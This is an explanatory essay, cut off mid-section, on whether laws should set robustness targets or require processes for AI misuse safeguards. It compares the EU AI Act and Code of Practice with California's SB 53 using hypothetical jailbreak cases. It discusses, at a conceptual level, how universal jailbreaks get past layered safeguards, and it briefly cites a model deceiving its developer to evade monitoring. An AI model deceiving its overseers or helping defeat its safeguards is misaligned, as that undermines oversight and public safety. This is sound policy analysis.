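# Should AI law set robustness targets for misuse safeguards or require processes?

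## What can a law require of misuse safeguards?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain laboratory methods and plan long projects. These abilities can also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use, but people sometimes get past them. The European Union and some American states now have laws on the most capable models, and whoever drafts such a law has to decide what to require of developers. The law could require a result, either safeguards that withstand a stated amount of attack or harm that stays below a stated level. It could instead require a process, in which the developer tests the model, writes down the risks, plans for them and reports what it did.

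### One safeguard in three layers

A developer that wants to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon can use several layers of safeguards. The first is refusal training, in which people or another AI model rate the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards answers that score well until it turns such requests down. The second is a filter, a separate AI classifier that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones it flags. The third is account monitoring, in which staff or software review usage logs and the developer closes accounts that look dangerous. Monitoring often works after the fact, when the user may already have an answer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists these layers among the ways to prevent misuse, along with limits on who gets access and readiness to withdraw a model quickly.

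A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a field, so whoever has it can reuse it. Robustness is how well a safeguard works when someone is trying to defeat it. A model that refuses every plain request for weapons help can still have poor robustness, because its safeguards may fail when a determined person tries other inputs.

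One common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that get past the safeguards. It can mislead even in a simple case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal training and the filter each stop 19 of every 20 hostile requests on their own. If the two layers failed independently, about 1 request in 400 would get through both. But an attacker looks for a request that gets past both layers rather than sending requests at random, and once he finds one, his own success rate may be close to 100%.

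### Where the law steps in

Regulators faced this kind of choice long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and classify each rule by the stage it regulates.

A technology-based rule applies to the firm's actions, specifying the equipment it must install or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule applies to the output. It sets what the firm must achieve or avoid but leaves the method open, as when a regulation caps workers' exposure to a chemical without saying how to stay under the cap. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own hazards, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong. American food-safety rules, for example, require meat processors to find the points in production where they can remove a hazard or cut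 it to an acceptable level, and to set their own limits for each. In debates about AI, performance-based and management-based rules are more often called outcome-based and process-based requirements.

Process-based rules vary a lot in how much they require. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that requires firms to write a plan for using less of them but not to carry it out. A process rule for AI could likewise require only a written plan, or it could require a developer to follow every line of its own safety framework, the written policy on how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability.

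Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure rules by purpose rather than giving them a separate stage. If the purpose is to inform the public, they treat disclosure as a goal that a regulator can pursue by any of the three routes. If the purpose is to make managers notice a risk and act on it, they count disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation, since a firm has to gather the information before it can publish it.

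Outcome-based rules also differ in what they target. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report by the National Academies, the American science advisory body, separates rules aimed at one link in the chain of causes from rules aimed at the final problem. A requirement that an electrical component pass a shock test is the first kind. A requirement to keep the workplace free from recognized hazards is the second kind, as is liability for an oil spill. For AI misuse, the first kind is a safeguard-performance target, which sets how well a safeguard must resist attack. The second is a residual-harm target, which limits the harm or risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

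The clauses below are invented. All of them concern the same biological-weapons safeguard.

| Kind of rule | Sample clause | What an inspector looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technology | The developer shall run a classifier over every request and every answer, and shall block whatever it flags as help with a biological weapon. | Whether the classifier is there and switched on |
| Outcome: safeguard-performance target | When an accredited laboratory attacks the model for 300 hours, no more than 1 attempt in 1,000 shall obtain help with a biological weapon. | The laboratory's result |
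| Outcome: residual-harm target | The developer shall ensure that the model, with its safeguards in place, does not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack, and shall pay for the damage if an attacker uses it in one. | An estimate of risk beforehand, or the damage afterwards |
| Process | Before release and every six months after it, the developer shall assess how people could misuse the model for biological weapons, choose safeguards to match, have outsiders attack them, and record and correct the faults they find. | Plans, test records and corrections |
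| Disclosure | The developer shall publish a description of these safeguards and the results of its tests of them. | The published document |

The differences show up when a safeguard fails. For example, a month after a model's release, a student might find a universal jailbreak, use it to get real help with weapons, and report it to the developer without anyone being hurt.

The developer has complied with the technology clause, since the classifier was running. It has also complied with the disclosure clause if it published everything required and the document was accurate. Compliance with the process clause depends on the developer's records. It has complied if it paid for serious outside testing and promptly fixes the one attack it missed, but not if it never tested.

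Under the performance target, an unchanged model can pass the test and then fail it a month later. One success out of an unknown number of attempts doesn't show whether the model meets the target, so the laboratory has to run its test again. If its testers now know the universal jailbreak and keep using it, the success rate will rise far above 1 in 1,000 and the developer will fail. A drafter would have to say whether the developer was in breach from the first day, from the day the jailbreak was discovered, or not at all if a fix follows quickly.

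The liability half of the residual-harm clause has no effect because there is no damage to pay for. The other half depends on someone's estimate of how much the risk of an attack rose, and on how large a rise counts as significant.

### Which kind suits which problem

According to Coglianese and Lazer, any kind of rule could be made to work if governments could do research, monitor firms and enforce rules at no cost. Since governments can't, two conditions largely determine which kind of rule will work.

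A performance standard is viable if the regulator can cheaply measure the output society cares about, or a proxy that tracks it closely. If firms have similar operations and their technology stays fairly stable over time, the regulator can find a good technique once and prescribe it for everybody. Management-based regulation has its best theoretical case where output is hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing, because the firms know things the regulator doesn't. But firms don't automatically want to spend money on the public's behalf, and Coglianese and Lazer expect costly plans to stay on paper unless the regulator can make firms take the social goal seriously.

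Misuse safeguards score poorly on the stability of the technology. A few large developers make broadly similar products, but their methods change quickly. Schuett and colleagues note that much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests had relied on training from human ratings, while newer research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A statute that prescribed the older method would have become outdated.

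The real disagreement is about measurement. Biological attacks are far too rare for a performance standard to be based on counting them, so it would need a proxy, and the obvious one is the attack success rate. The case for a safeguard-performance target therefore depends on testers being able to measure resistance to attack reliably, and on a better score meaning less harm. A limit on factory emissions depends on the same two assumptions, but the instruments for measuring emissions are good and the chemistry is well understood.

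In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum apply Coglianese's earlier scheme to AI and firmly favor management-based rules. They argue that models differ in design, training and data, that people use them for almost anything, and that the possible harms range from car crashes to biased hiring. Harmful outputs are therefore too many or too hard to define for an outside regulator to write a performance test for each.

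That argument is strong against a general performance standard for "AI safety" but weaker against a target for one safeguard in one field. Where a risk is well specified, Coglianese and Crum would accept a narrow prescriptive or performance rule on top of the management duties, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis line when a user asks how to harm himself. Weapons help differs from this example because the would-be weapon maker is trying to defeat the safeguard, whereas the user in crisis is generally not trying to stop the chatbot from giving the phone number. A rule about how a model answers a plain request is much easier to write and check than a rule about how it withstands attack.

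Schuett and colleagues lean the other way on this point. Because techniques for preventing misuse will keep changing, they think standard-setting bodies should avoid dictating practices and could instead set objectives for developers, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking. They mention this example in passing and don't explain how anyone would measure the level. Coglianese and Crum use the speed of technical change to argue for process rules, but it can also support a target, which stays valid when methods change as long as the test is kept up to date.

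### Mixtures

Few laws use only one kind of requirement. The National Academies' 2018 report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* notes that regulators often combine them, and that management-system rules tend to come with narrower rules on specific sources of risk. A single clause can also combine two kinds, as when a duty to wear protective equipment that has passed a fire test prescribes a means and sets a performance standard for it. Coglianese and Crum read the EU's AI Act as a similar mixture of flat bans on certain uses and a continuing duty to manage risk for high-risk systems.

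Approval regulation, the system that the US Food and Drug Administration applies to new medicines, combines a process duty with a judgment on the result. The firm must run tests, and the regulator uses the data to decide whether the product may go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, find that the regulator's veto gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator's bar for release is usually higher than the firm's own. But they stress how much the system depends on measurable risk. Drug regulators mostly know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and have statistical models of how often they occur. For the most advanced AI models, Carpenter and Ezell see deep uncertainty about what the harms even are. Approval regulation therefore needs good tests at least as much as a fixed target does.

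### Specific or vague is a separate choice

People often conflate the choice between outcome and process with the choice between broad principles and specific rules. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the second choice with a driving example, in which a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, with a range of options between them. They also report that writers use "outcome-based" and "management-based" as other names for regulation by principle, and that scholars disagree about whether these terms are synonyms.

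A law on misuse safeguards can require a result or a process, and either kind of requirement can be exact or loose. "No more than 1 attempt in 1,000" and "safeguards shall be robust" both require a result. "Commission 300 hours of outside attack testing every six months" and "manage the risk of misuse responsibly" both require a process. In each pair, the first is exact and the second is loose. A process rule can therefore be strict, and an outcome rule without a number or a test may require very little.

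Specific rules give firms certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and invite box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce, because the regulator has to judge case by case. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation of advanced AI start mostly with principles, under close oversight, and become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. They also point out that the detail can go in the statute, an agency's regulations or a voluntary technical standard. A parliament could therefore require robust safeguards without setting a numerical target in the act, and leave the target to a body that can revise it every year.

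Vague wording can also hide whether a law requires an outcome or a process. Many laws require "appropriate" or "adequate" measures, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 uses similar language about robustness. In the case of the student's jailbreak, a regulator could treat "appropriate" as describing a process, and ask whether the developer chose and tested its safeguards as a competent developer would have done with the knowledge it had at the time. Or the regulator could treat the word as setting an outcome, and conclude that a safeguard that let a student get weapons help was plainly not appropriate. The developer can't tell from the text which reading it will face.

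Engineers have long worked to standards for things that sometimes fail. Coglianese and Crum see no difficulty in holding an AI-assisted braking system to the ordinary test for brakes, although some brakes will fail on the road. But brakes have to withstand conditions like wet roads, while a model's safeguards have to withstand people who want weapons help and search for an input that gets past them. Can a law hold a developer to a result when some of those people will succeed?

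## How does the European Union judge whether misuse safeguards are adequate?

European law requires a developer to show that the risk left over with its safeguards in place is acceptable, and the developer itself defines "acceptable". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can then dispute the definition, the tests or the conclusion. The law doesn't set how many hours a safeguard must hold out or what share of attacks it must stop, and a successful attack doesn't automatically put the developer in breach.

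### From the Act to the Code

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Providers must evaluate these models by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack the model. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which come from the most advanced capabilities and could do serious harm at scale, for example to public health or public security. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure against intruders.

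Article 55 doesn't mention filters, refusals or jailbreaks, and it doesn't specify how far a provider has to reduce a risk. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard appears. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission some other "adequate" means of compliance. Providers therefore don't have to sign the Code, but they still have to comply with Article 55, and even full adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence that they do.

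According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. The Code has three chapters, and the Safety and Security chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, set out ten commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Every signatory has to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model.

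### The provider draws the tiers

The assessment begins with what the model can do. For each of the four risks, Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to define measurable tiers of capability, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

For biological weapons, a provider might define three tiers (the wording here is invented). At tier 1, the model gives no more help than a search engine. At tier 2, it can guide someone with a biology degree through making a known agent. At tier 3, it can help experts design a new one. The provider's safety framework must also outline which safeguards the model would need at each tier.

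The word "measurable" applies to the tier, not the safeguard. The provider must be able to tell whether its model has reached tier 2, but it can choose whether to specify a measurable level of jailbreak resistance that a tier 2 model needs.

Next, the provider has to describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method keeps the risk acceptable. It also has to add a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues give three reasons for the margin: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get round the safeguards or switch them off. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't set its size. One provider might require tier 3 safeguards as soon as its model comes close to tier 3. Another might estimate the risk as though its filter had failed, leaving only refusal training and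 account monitoring.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk by adding safeguards and, where necessary, withholding or restricting the model, and then repeat the whole assessment. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a fixed result, because it rules out releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable. But the signatory itself sets the criteria, runs most of the tests and makes the decision.

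### "Sufficiently robust" for what?

Measure 5.1, the main rule on misuse safeguards, requires a signatory's safety mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Examples of such pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so signatories can choose their safeguards but must make them robust. The measure lists filters, refusal training and staged access as options, as well as more experimental techniques, such as those that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour.

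The glossary defines neither "sufficiently" nor "robust". The best clue to their meaning is Commitment 5, which Measure 5.1 implements. The mitigations under that commitment are meant to ensure that the systemic risks are acceptable, so a safeguard is sufficiently robust if the remaining risk meets the criteria that the provider wrote under Measure 4.1.

This makes the EU's rule a hybrid. "Robust" describes a result, so on its own it reads like a safeguard-performance target. But how much robustness is enough depends on the remaining risk, as it would under a residual-harm target. The AI Office mostly has to judge that risk from the provider's tests, records and reasoning, much as it would under a process rule.

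The Code is more specific about model theft. Each signatory must name the attackers that its security will keep out. These must include a group that the glossary describes as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and start with no access to the company. An appendix lists specific protections, including the strength of the encryption. The Code has no comparable description of the person who wants to jailbreak a model. The nearest equivalent is in Appendix 3.2, which requires the people testing a model's abilities to match the skill of the misusers in risk scenarios that the provider writes.

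### How hard the provider has to test

Appendix 3.3 ties the amount of safeguard testing to how much the release decision depends on the safeguards. A light test of a filter is enough if a tier 1 model would be acceptable without it, but if a tier 2 model is acceptable only because the filter works, the test has to be broad and deep, and testers have to attack the filter. The provider must use at least state-of-the-art techniques. It has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective later.

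The Code's requirements for testing are fairly concrete. Results must be reproducible and must carry over to conditions outside the test. Testers need technical skill and knowledge of the field, and suitable qualifications include, for example, a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. But it gives no number for the result a test should produce.

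Appendix 3.5 also requires independent evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second applies when the provider looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. The provider must then treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report how it met the conditions for the exception.

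That second exception is understandable, because few people are likely to know about both biological weapons and attacks on AI models, and a shortage of testers could otherwise block every release. But the penalty for having no outside test, "extra uncertainty", is vague. One provider might respond by delaying its model by three months and another by adding a paragraph to its report.

### The written case for release

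The provider documents all of this in a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, it must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe each safeguard, explain how the safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1, and state their limitations.

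The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the provider to wait for approval, whereas the maker of a new medicine has to.

The provider also has to update the report when something seriously weakens its justification. On a natural reading of the Code, the student's discovery of a universal jailbreak a month after release doesn't by itself show that the provider broke its commitments. It gives the provider a reason to reassess the risk within a reasonable time, and to add safeguards or restrict the model if the risk is no longer acceptable. The provider would risk breaching its commitments if it ignored the student, or if its original justification relied on tests that no competent team would have accepted.

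### A jailbreak after 40 hours

Suppose a provider has placed its model in tier 2 of the invented scheme above. Outside testers attack the safeguards and find a universal jailbreak after 40 hours. The provider fixes the fault that the jailbreak exploited and wants to release the model.

The Code has no pass mark to compare the 40 hours with, so the assessment depends on the argument the provider bases on that number. The AI Office could challenge that argument at several points.

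| What the provider has to show | How the AI Office could disagree |
|---|---|
| How much the model could help with a biological weapon if the safeguards failed (Measures 4.1 and 7.3) | The ability tests were too weak, and the model belongs in tier 3 |
| Who the testers were, what access they had and how they counted the hours (Measure 7.3) | The likely misusers are more skilled, or have better tools |
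| What else would stop an attacker who has the jailbreak (Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3) | Nobody attacked the other layers, so their strength is a guess |
| How large a margin it added for safeguards that fail (Measure 4.1) | The margin ignores how easily people can share a jailbreak |
| When the justification would stop holding (Measure 7.2) | The conditions are so loose that nothing would ever trigger them |

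The number can mean quite different things. Forty hours could be one person's working week or half a day's work by ten people. If five teams took part, and one succeeded after 40 hours while the other four gave up after 100 hours each, that would be one success in 440 hours of work. If all five succeeded after 40 hours each, that would be five successes in 200 hours, and the safeguard would look far worse. A provider could describe either result by reporting that testers "needed 40 hours".

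The provider's best argument is probably that the filter isn't the only barrier. If account monitoring shuts an account after two hours of hostile requests, an attacker needs 20 accounts to put in 40 hours. But the argument only works if somebody tested the monitoring. Companies may well exempt their testers from account closures so the work can continue, in which case the 40-hour test doesn't show whether monitoring would have caught them.

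The AI Office's best reply is probably that jailbreaks can be reused. The first attacker spends 40 hours, but if he posts the jailbreak online, the next attacker spends only a few minutes. The provider would need evidence of how quickly it detects and fixes new jailbreaks. Fixing the one the testers found doesn't help much, because a second team might find another just as quickly.

The AI Office could also point to the attacker described in the Code's rules on theft. Ten professionals working 160 hours a month for three months would put in 4,800 hours, 120 times what the testers needed. That description doesn't bind the provider on jailbreaks, and the provider could answer that a group with ten experts and €1 million isn't the one that most needs a chatbot's help. That answer is reasonable for a tier 2 model, where the worry is a lone biology graduate, but much weaker for a tier 3 model,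 which is dangerous because of what it can do for experts.

To reject the report, the AI Office has to find a fault in the justification. It can't say that the law requires 50 hours. Nor can the provider claim that it passed because a competitor released a model after a 30-hour result. Measure 5.1 requires providers to take their release strategy into account, so the same 40 hours might be enough for a model that only vetted laboratories can use but too little for one that anyone with an email address can use. That flexibility makes sense for managing risk, but it means that a provider can't be sure before release whether the AI Office will agree.

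### What the AI Office can do about weak safeguards

Providers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's mildest formal power comes from *Article 91*, in its consolidated text of the AI Act, which lets it require the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, *Article 92* of the same text allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

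The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which became law on 20 July, lets the Commission request access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the systems that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try. In the 40-hour case, the AI Office could therefore hire its own experts to attack the same safeguards and see how long they take.

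Article 93, as worded in *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, then gives the Commission three options. It may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which include duties such as documentation. It may request measures to mitigate a risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. Or it may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

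The first option doesn't mention Article 55, which covers misuse safeguards. On this wording, the Commission would have to evaluate a model before it could request better safeguards under the second option, and a badly written Model Report wouldn't be enough. The third option, which includes recalling a model, requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so a recall looks easier on paper than requesting a stronger filter. A provider hoping to exploit this would have to check it against the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act.

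If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission has to find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. For misuse safeguards, this makes the provider's process important. A provider that tested carefully, reported honestly and still missed a jailbreak has a good defence against a charge of negligence, even if the jailbreak did damage. Giving the Commission misleading information is a separate ground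 for a fine. If the provider in the example had not disclosed that a second team broke the safeguards in five hours, it could be fined for that omission whether or not the safeguards were adequate.

The Commission made its first visible use of these powers within weeks. Borak (2026) reported for the news service MLex that by 26 August 2026 it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The requests covered the companies' safety and security measures and how they train their models. They followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Thirty companies is a lot for rules that apply only to the most advanced models, so some recipients probably have only the lighter duties that cover all general-purpose models. The requests also don't mean that the Commission has found any company's safeguards inadequate.

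Most of the supervision is less formal. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. The AI Office has held these dialogues since 2025, and most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

Dialogue suits a standard as open as "sufficiently robust" because the AI Office and the provider can discuss a particular model and test. But other companies and the public may learn little from it, for example if the AI Office tells one provider in private that 40 hours is too short for a tier 2 model. A published decision would clarify what "sufficiently" means so that other companies could plan for it, but formal decisions will be rare if dialogue works.

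Applying a case-by-case standard also takes many skilled people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement ahead. The group recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Evidence that nobody can compare

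Even a well-staffed AI Office would struggle with the material it receives. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 technical report by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, criticises how much discretion providers have over evaluating, documenting and communicating biological risks. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare providers' evidence. GovAI also finds that evaluations focus on the standard public version of a model and cover trusted-access programmes, in which a company opens a model to selected users on different terms, less consistently. Outsiders can see little of how providers respond to worrying findings.

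In the 40-hour example, the AI Office therefore can't tell whether 40 hours is good. If another provider reports 400 hours for a similar model, its safeguards may be ten times harder to break, or its testers may have been less skilled or had to find a jailbreak that worked on a wider range of questions.

One of GovAI's nine recommendations is that providers report evaluations of how well their safeguards perform and how robust they are against biological misuse. In a more detailed earlier report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), GovAI argues that companies should use shared benchmarks and report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have. Companies should also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a filter that blocked every biology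 question would score well against attackers but prevent students from using the model to learn biology. They would need to report separate results for each version of the model they offer.

Providers who have signed the Code must already submit their test results and explain how their safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1. GovAI wants to add a common form for that evidence, not a minimum score. Some of its October recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

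GovAI belongs to a consortium that won a contract to give the AI Office technical help on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as SecureBio (2026), another member, announced in February. GovAI therefore probably knows the problem well, but its field would grow if the EU asked for more standardised testing.

The drafters had reasons for leaving so much open. Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's recitals that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". They wanted to credit providers that reach equal or better safety more efficiently, and they worried that a fixed text would go out of date as models improved. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, had earlier co-written *From Principles to Rules*, which advises starting broad and adding detail later. The Code's contrast between theft and jailbreaks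 fits that advice. The drafters could name a strength for encryption because it is an old and settled technology.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a similar point about jailbreaks. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) doesn't recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because measuring how well they withstand new kinds of attack is still an active area of research. AI companies have an obvious interest in avoiding fixed targets, but GovAI, which wants stricter reporting, also finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

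These arguments justify letting providers choose their safeguards much more than they justify letting providers choose how to report the results. A provider can invent a new kind of filter and still report how many testers attacked it, for how long, with what access and with what success. A standard form carries some risk, since companies may build safeguards that do well on the benchmark and neglect attacks it leaves out. But the AI Office could revise the form as methods change, and without one it has to judge each provider's 40 hours almost in isolation.

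## Can a developer with weak safeguards break the American state laws?

A developer complies with California's law on advanced AI if it publishes a safety framework, follows it and describes it honestly, even if people can easily get past its safeguards. It doesn't have to convince anyone that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas in the EU it would have to convince the AI Office. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

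### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A client note from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

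The act covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Under that wording, an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model step by step probably falls outside the definition, so a developer's framework wouldn't have to address it.

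A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. Four of them matter most for misuse safeguards:

- how it sets and tests the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies mitigations based on those tests
- how it reviews whether the mitigations are adequate when it decides on a release
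- how it uses third parties to assess whether the mitigations work

The act doesn't define "adequate" or set a minimum for any of the four. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

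Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and tampering with a model's weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A jailbreak alone isn't on the list, so the developer wouldn't have to report the student's universal jailbreak, which hurt nobody.

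A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not misdescribe their compliance with their own frameworks. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause lists four failures by a large developer: not publishing or sending a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with its own framework. Having weak safeguards isn't on the list. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't mention these developers.

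A company with $20 billion of annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU could fine a company of similar size about €600 million. The California act doesn't explain how to count violations, so an Attorney General might multiply the penalty by treating each release or each false statement as a separate violation.

### The careful developer gets the fine

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Each is large enough for the full set of duties to apply, and each has a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a known agent.

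Alder promises in its framework that it won't release such a model until outside testers have attacked the safeguards for 300 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The testers find one after 250 hours. Alder fixes the fault, decides another 300 hours of testing would take too long, and releases the model.

Birch promises in its framework that its own staff will attack the safeguards for ten hours and that management will consider the result. The staff find a universal jailbreak after five hours. Management considers this for an afternoon and releases the model unchanged.

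Alder has failed to comply with its own framework, so the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If Alder also claimed in its transparency report that the model met the framework's release conditions, that is probably a second violation. Birch has done everything it promised, so it hasn't broken the law by releasing a model that its own staff could quickly jailbreak. It must still summarize its risk assessment honestly, and it would be in legal trouble if it advertised "industry-leading protection against misuse".

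SB 53 therefore enforces a safeguard-performance target only against a developer that voluntarily published one. Alder's 300-hour target became legally binding on Alder when it was published, but it doesn't bind Birch.

Birch can't publish a framework with no protocols. The act defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a page that promised only good intentions might not count as one. The Attorney General could then treat it as a failure to publish a compliant document. But Birch's ten hours are a specific, easily checked protocol, which is lawful even though it sets a low bar.

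Alder broke the law because it left the old promise in its framework. It could also have complied by cutting the 300 hours to 250 and dropping the condition about jailbreaks the day before release. The act gives it 30 days to publish a change and the reasons for it, so the public might not have learned of the lower standard until a month after the model came out.

A lawyer who saw this happen would tell the next client to promise less. The client would change "we will not release until" to "we aim to" and remove the number of hours. This weak-promise problem arises when the law enforces only what a firm has promised, because specific promises then add much more legal risk than vague ones.

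The strength of the incentive depends partly on the penalty. A maximum of $1 million gives Alder little reason either to keep an expensive promise or to weaken it in advance. Raising the penalty to $100 million would make Alder much more careful about both keeping promises and making them. Without some minimum standard, a tougher penalty could lead developers to promise less in their frameworks.

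Alder also has reasons not to weaken its framework. It would have to justify the change in public, and its employees and customers might object. If it has signed the EU's Code, it also has to show the AI Office that its safeguards are sufficiently robust, and a framework as thin as Birch's would make that harder. The whistleblower rules help when a firm keeps its promises only on paper. Employees who manage these risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. An engineer who knew that Alder had skipped the second 300 hours would be well placed to report it.

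SB 53 also leaves other laws in place. If someone used Birch's model in an attack, the victims could try to sue Birch for negligence, and the five-hour result would be evidence against the company. But nobody could normally bring that claim until someone had been hurt.

### The standards that lawmakers dropped

Both California and New York first passed bills under which Birch would have been in much more trouble.

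The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (August 2024), known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before release, the developer had to take "reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A separate clause banned releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable such a harm.

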